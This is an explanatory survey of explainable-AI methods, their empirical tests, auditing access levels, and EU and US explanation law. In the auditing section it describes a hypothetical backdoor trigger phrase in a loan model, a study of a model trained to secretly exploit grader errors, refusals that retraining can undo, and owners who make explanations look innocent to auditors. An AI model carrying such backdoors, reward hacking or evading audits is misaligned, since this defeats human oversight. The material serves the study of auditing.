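*GRANITE* (2026) addresses two causes of disagreement, interactions and correlated features, by dividing the inputs into regions where these have little effect. In the loan model, dividing applicants by payment record removes the interaction. A steady income then adds 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and all methods that use a zero fill give those figures. But no division can separate income from home ownership, because the two always vary together.

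Explanations can also differ because of the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models of different types whose predictions agreed, and the explanations still differed. It attributes this to the type of model, which the analyst may have chosen for convenience.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different methods explain it alike, with developers choosing how much disagreement to allow. This may make the model easier to explain, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing model. Agreement also doesn't prove that the explanations are right, since two methods that replace removed inputs with the same bad values can make the same mistake.

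### Predicting what a model will do

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people learn nothing from it. One check is whether it helps them predict the model's output. In a forward test, people predict the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and usually an explanation, then predict what the model will do when the input changes.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 answers. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer. They also had to answer every question,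 unlike the students in the earlier study of anchors, who could say "I don't know".

The models classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on the census data. The table shows how many percentage points they gained, with 95% confidence intervals.

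| Explanation | Movie reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Most similar typical example | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Steps that change the decision | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the census data has an interval that excludes zero. With ten comparisons, a result at least that strong would turn up about 13% of the time even if no explanation had any effect. The intervals are wide enough that several of the other methods could have helped by ten points without the study detecting it.

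The students also rated the explanations, but the ratings didn't predict how much an explanation would help them in the counterfactual test. They gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, although it had no clear effect on their predictions. A company that chooses explanation software based on users' ratings may therefore pick one that doesn't help them predict what the model will do.

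People can struggle to predict a model's output even when they can see the whole model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider readable. Accuracy fell as the number of operations in the calculation rose.

Researchers sometimes save money by using language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped.

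### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the intuitive idea that people who can see how a model works are better at catching its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

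In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no more likely than the others to follow the model's advice on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these errors less than people who couldn't.

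Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected more of the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note about the apartments' unusual features, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

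The participants saw the model's actual formula, not LIME weights or Shapley values. But a chart of thirty Shapley values also gives people a lot to read, and it is less accurate than a formula. A bank could apply the simple remedies by asking loan officers to form a view before they see the model's score, or by flagging unusual applicants.

### Persuading and informing

Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. The added trust can improve people's decisions even if the explanation contains no useful information, so an experiment that finds better decisions is easy to misread as evidence that the explanation was informative.

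Suppose people make yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right 80% of the time. They give the model's answer if they accept its advice and the opposite answer if they reject it.

| | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 85% | 85% | 71% |
| Explanation that informs | 85% | 30% | 82% |

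The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by nine points, although it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. A notice saying "trust the model more" could have raised accuracy as much, and accepting every prediction would have given 80% accuracy. Researchers can distinguish explanations that inform people from those that only persuade them only if the experiment includes enough wrong predictions and the acceptance rate for those is reported separately.

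Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. People working with the model sometimes outperformed both the model alone and people alone, but explanations didn't increase that advantage.

A fault is even harder to find when nobody suspects it and it is less visible than the snow in the wolf photographs. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading cues, then tested whether explanations could help someone who didn't know the cue in advance discover it. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes made a model appear to rely on a misleading cue when it didn't.

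## What is gained and lost by treating a model as a black box

An investigator who could examine the model's internals might have found some of the faults that explanations failed to reveal in those experiments. Treating the model as a black box rules that out, but it allows methods that work on any model, including models whose owners won't give access to the internals.

### What queries can establish

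*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, mainly because its outputs are direct evidence of how it will behave in practice. Suppose a bank refuses everyone under 21 before its loan model runs. An auditor could find this rule by submitting test applications, but would miss it by studying only the model's formula. If the bank replaced the formula with a neural network, the auditor could submit the same applications again and compare the two.

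Test applications don't show which part of the system produced a result, though. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that an outsider can't study the filters on a system's inputs and outputs separately from the model. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter stopped it. The difference matters if the developer later releases the model without the filter.

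Queries also add up, especially for methods such as resampling, which can take thousands of runs for one chain of reasoning.

### A phrase that nobody tries

Suppose a language model scores loan applications written as letters. It behaves normally unless a letter contains the words "quiet amber harbour", in which case it approves the loan. An investigator who doesn't know this tests it with letters of 100 words, each word drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000. The phrase could start at any of 98 positions, so the chance that a letter contains it is about

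98 / 10,000³ ≈ 1 in 10 billion

Real letters would be a better test if real applicants sometimes use the phrase. The last column is based on the assumption that one real letter in a million contains it.

| Queries | Chance of hitting the phrase, random words | Chance of hitting the phrase, real letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 9% | Almost 100% |

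A 95% chance of finding the phrase takes about three million real letters. At one cent per query, that costs $30,000, and the search could still miss a rarer phrase. A surrogate fitted to a few thousand letters would almost certainly miss the phrase, yet could still match the model on every letter held out to test it. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

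Searches that use each output to choose the next input can do much better than random testing, but only if the outputs change as the inputs get closer to the one sought. Here, a letter with two of the three words gets an ordinary score, so the scores can't guide the search to the third.

Input ablation is much better at explaining a strange output than at finding one. Once someone has a letter containing the phrase, removing any one of its three words restores the ordinary score, so 101 queries are enough to identify the phrase.

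### Two mechanisms with the same outputs

The bank could replace its loan formula with a table that stores the score for each of the eight possible inputs. The formula and the table would give identical answers to every query, so no method that relies only on queries could tell them apart.

An applicant has no reason to care whether the bank uses the formula or the table, but an engineer who has to modify the system does. Changing the 0.3 in the formula affects everyone with a steady income, while changing one entry in the table affects only one kind of applicant.

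The same question comes up with language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", but it might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt doesn't show which it did, because it could answer "Sacramento" either way. Lindsey and colleagues found activity inside the model that represented Texas and replaced it with the activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

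### What gradients add

In a neural network, one backward pass calculates the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, for all inputs at once. This takes as much computation as a few ordinary queries. Someone without access to the model's internals can estimate the same rates by making small changes to the inputs, but Casper and colleagues describe this as an inefficient substitute for something that inside access provides easily.

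Access to gradients mainly reduces the number of queries needed to explain a model. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their gradients with respect to the inputs are also the same, so they can't show which mechanism a network uses. An attribution method that gives identical scores to models with identical behaviour has "implementation invariance", one of the formal properties that Sarpong and Commey list.

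A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If a lender's model switches from refusal to approval when an applicant has been in a job for six years, the gradient at five years is zero. A decision tree's output changes only in such jumps, so gradients are of no use for boosted trees.

Even for neural networks, gradient-based explanations had mixed results in the tests described in the previous section.

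### Ablating parts of the network

An investigator with full access can also disable a component, such as a group of units, and record how the output changes. This can distinguish between mechanisms that queries can't tell apart, as in the Dallas example, and can show which component to repair.

One experiment suggests that inside access helps people find faults they weren't told about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal: to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting their errors. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Since the successful teams also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much the internals contributed, and four teams are a small sample.

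Internal ablation has many of the same problems as input ablation. The investigator has to replace the disabled component's output with something, such as zero or an average, that the rest of the network may never have received in training. Other components can also mask the effect of disabling one. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often partly compensated.

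Interpreting the results also takes a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues studied the network through a more readable replacement they had built to imitate its internal steps, then checked their conclusions by intervening in the original. The replacement is itself a surrogate, so its fidelity is also in question. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

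Looking inside the model doesn't guarantee finding the rare phrase either. If every unit responds normally to ordinary letters, an investigator who studies only those letters won't notice anything unusual. But the network must contain some component that recognises the phrase, so the investigator at least has something to search for.

### What auditors lose without inside access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

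| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, with permission to retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results |

A main argument for white-box access is that queries can prove a fault exists but can't show that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals to please them. With queries alone, the auditor can collect examples and look for differences. With access to the internals, the auditor can also test whether the model's internal activity reveals the user's politics. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers to the user's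 politics than finding no differences in the examples.

The test is less conclusive in practice. A simple classifier might fail to find information that the network stores in a complicated form. Even if the classifier finds the information, the network may not use it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

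Their case for retraining is simpler. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the ability can remain, and further training on a few examples can bring it back. An auditor who can only query the model sees the refusals but can't retrain it to find out how easily they disappear.

Outside-the-box access, such as access to the developer's documentation, can help even if the auditor never examines the model's internals. Documentation might show that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training examples, so the auditor would know where to look for bias. A list of the tests that the developer has already run saves the auditor from repeating them.

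Casper and colleagues also warn that an owner who knows how auditors will probe a model can make its explanations look innocent.

Developers have objected to deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

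The more serious objection is that auditors might leak a valuable or dangerous model. Casper and colleagues suggest either letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the model's parameters or having them work at the developer's offices. They compare the second option to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Designing an interface that is both secure and flexible is an open problem.

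### Checking explanations against a sample of decisions

Some auditors can't choose their own queries. A consumer group might collect the decisions and explanations that a bank has sent to its customers and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many explained decisions such a group would need.

In this audit, an explanation is a simple rule together with the region where it is supposed to hold. For an anchor such as "applicants with a steady income and no missed payments get a loan", the region is everyone who meets both conditions. The auditor finds other applicants in that region and counts how often the bank's decision contradicts the rule. If the decision contradicts it for more than a share γ of them, the explanation counts as bad. The auditor wants to estimate what share of explanations are bad.

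The number of cases depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region of any explanation. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share and ε₁ is the leeway in applying the threshold γ. If γ and both tolerances are 0.1, the second term is 10,000/λ. That makes 40,000 explained decisions if every explanation covers at least a quarter of customers, and ten million if some cover only one in a thousand.

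The dependence on λ has also been proved nearly unavoidable. Any auditing method will fail at least a third of the time on some models and explanations unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, even when the explanations are as simple as anchors.

The regions can be extremely small. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. Each explanation draws a flat boundary within a ball around the case being explained. For any point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that is about one case in 20,000. With 30, it is about one in 69 trillion, so the auditor would never see a second case to compare with the first.

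Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations of complex models, and that a third party with more access has to do it. Their result supports this for groups that only collect decisions. An auditor who can query the model can create test cases in the region the rule covers instead of waiting for customers who fall there. But these cases may be unrealistic, and the rule is supposed to hold for real people.

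Shapley values don't fit this framework because they have no specified region where they should hold. This makes them harder to check. A bank that reports a Shapley value of 0.2 for one applicant's income hasn't said what should happen to any other applicant.

### A right to an explanation in the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered an explanation of this kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

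The CJEU ruled that EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

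We can check whether attribution scores would meet this standard by returning to the applicant who had missed payments, had no steady income or home, and scored 0.2 when the bank required 0.4.

| Feature | Shapley value, marginal fill | Shapley value, conditional fill | Score if only this feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income | −0.175 | −0.092 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.125 | −0.117 | 0.4 |
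| No home | 0 | −0.092 | 0.2 |

The counterfactuals in the last column are the kind of information the CJEU described. The Shapley values don't show which changes would have been enough, and they could easily mislead the applicant. Someone who added back the 0.175 for income would expect a score of 0.375, which is still a refusal. The conditional fill also suggests that the bank used home ownership, which it didn't. Attribution scores alone would probably not be enough, but the bank could produce the counterfactuals with three more queries.

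The applicant would still have to trust the bank's figures. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's, so that she could check the explanation. This is much like the audit that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse. The CJEU did not give her a right to such a list. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give it to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A judge or regulator may therefore look inside a model that the applicant can only see from outside.

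### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision, people significantly affected by it can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

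It is less clear when people can use this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act but kept Article 86's start date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed parts include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For credit scoring and similar uses, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is therefore formally in force but may have little practical effect before then.

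Even after that date, the amended act covers high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this exemption applies to Article 86 too, so a bank that kept its old model unchanged might not owe anyone an explanation under the act.

Attribution scores could help explain the "main elements" of a decision if it followed the model's output, but they can't show what role the system played. If a loan officer overruled the model, or looked at its score only after deciding, even perfect Shapley values for that score would not explain why the applicant was refused.

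### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires something closer to an attribution. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system actually scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

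The commentary allows more than one way to choose the reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In a scorecard that adds up points, the difference between the applicant's score on a factor and that average is exactly the factor's Shapley value with a marginal fill. A conditional fill would be risky because it could lead the bank to give the lack of a home as a reason, even though its formula never scores that. A zero fill would produce no reasons, since every feature is already zero.

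Another accepted way is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. In the loan model, those people score 0.4 and have a clean payment record but no steady income. The applicant differs from them only in having missed payments, so the missed payments are the sole reason. If the applicant is instead compared with all applicants, the main reason is the lack of a steady income. Both answers describe the formula correctly, and a lender could defend either. Attribution scores can therefore satisfy the American rule fairly well, partly because it requires less. An applicant who learns the principal reasons still doesn't know what would have led to an approval.

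### What bank supervisors want to know

Bank supervisors, by contrast, need explanations to judge whether a bank can rely on its model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidance on the use of models from supervisors in five countries. Few of the documents mention explainability, but many of their requirements depend on it. For example, people who weren't involved in building a model have to check that it is conceptually sound, and its users should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs don't make sense.

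Attribution scores can't meet these requirements alone. They might show that a model relies heavily on income, but not whether its assumptions will hold in a recession, when the data may differ from anything in the bank's records. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They also cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that insurers could be required to use tools such as Shapley values or LIME with complex models, as long as they recognise the tools' limitations. The guidance says insurers should consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

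Rudin would make that preference much stronger, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance. They suggest that supervisors could allow complex models with safeguards. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum for the result, which limits the damage from a model's mistakes even if nobody can explain them.
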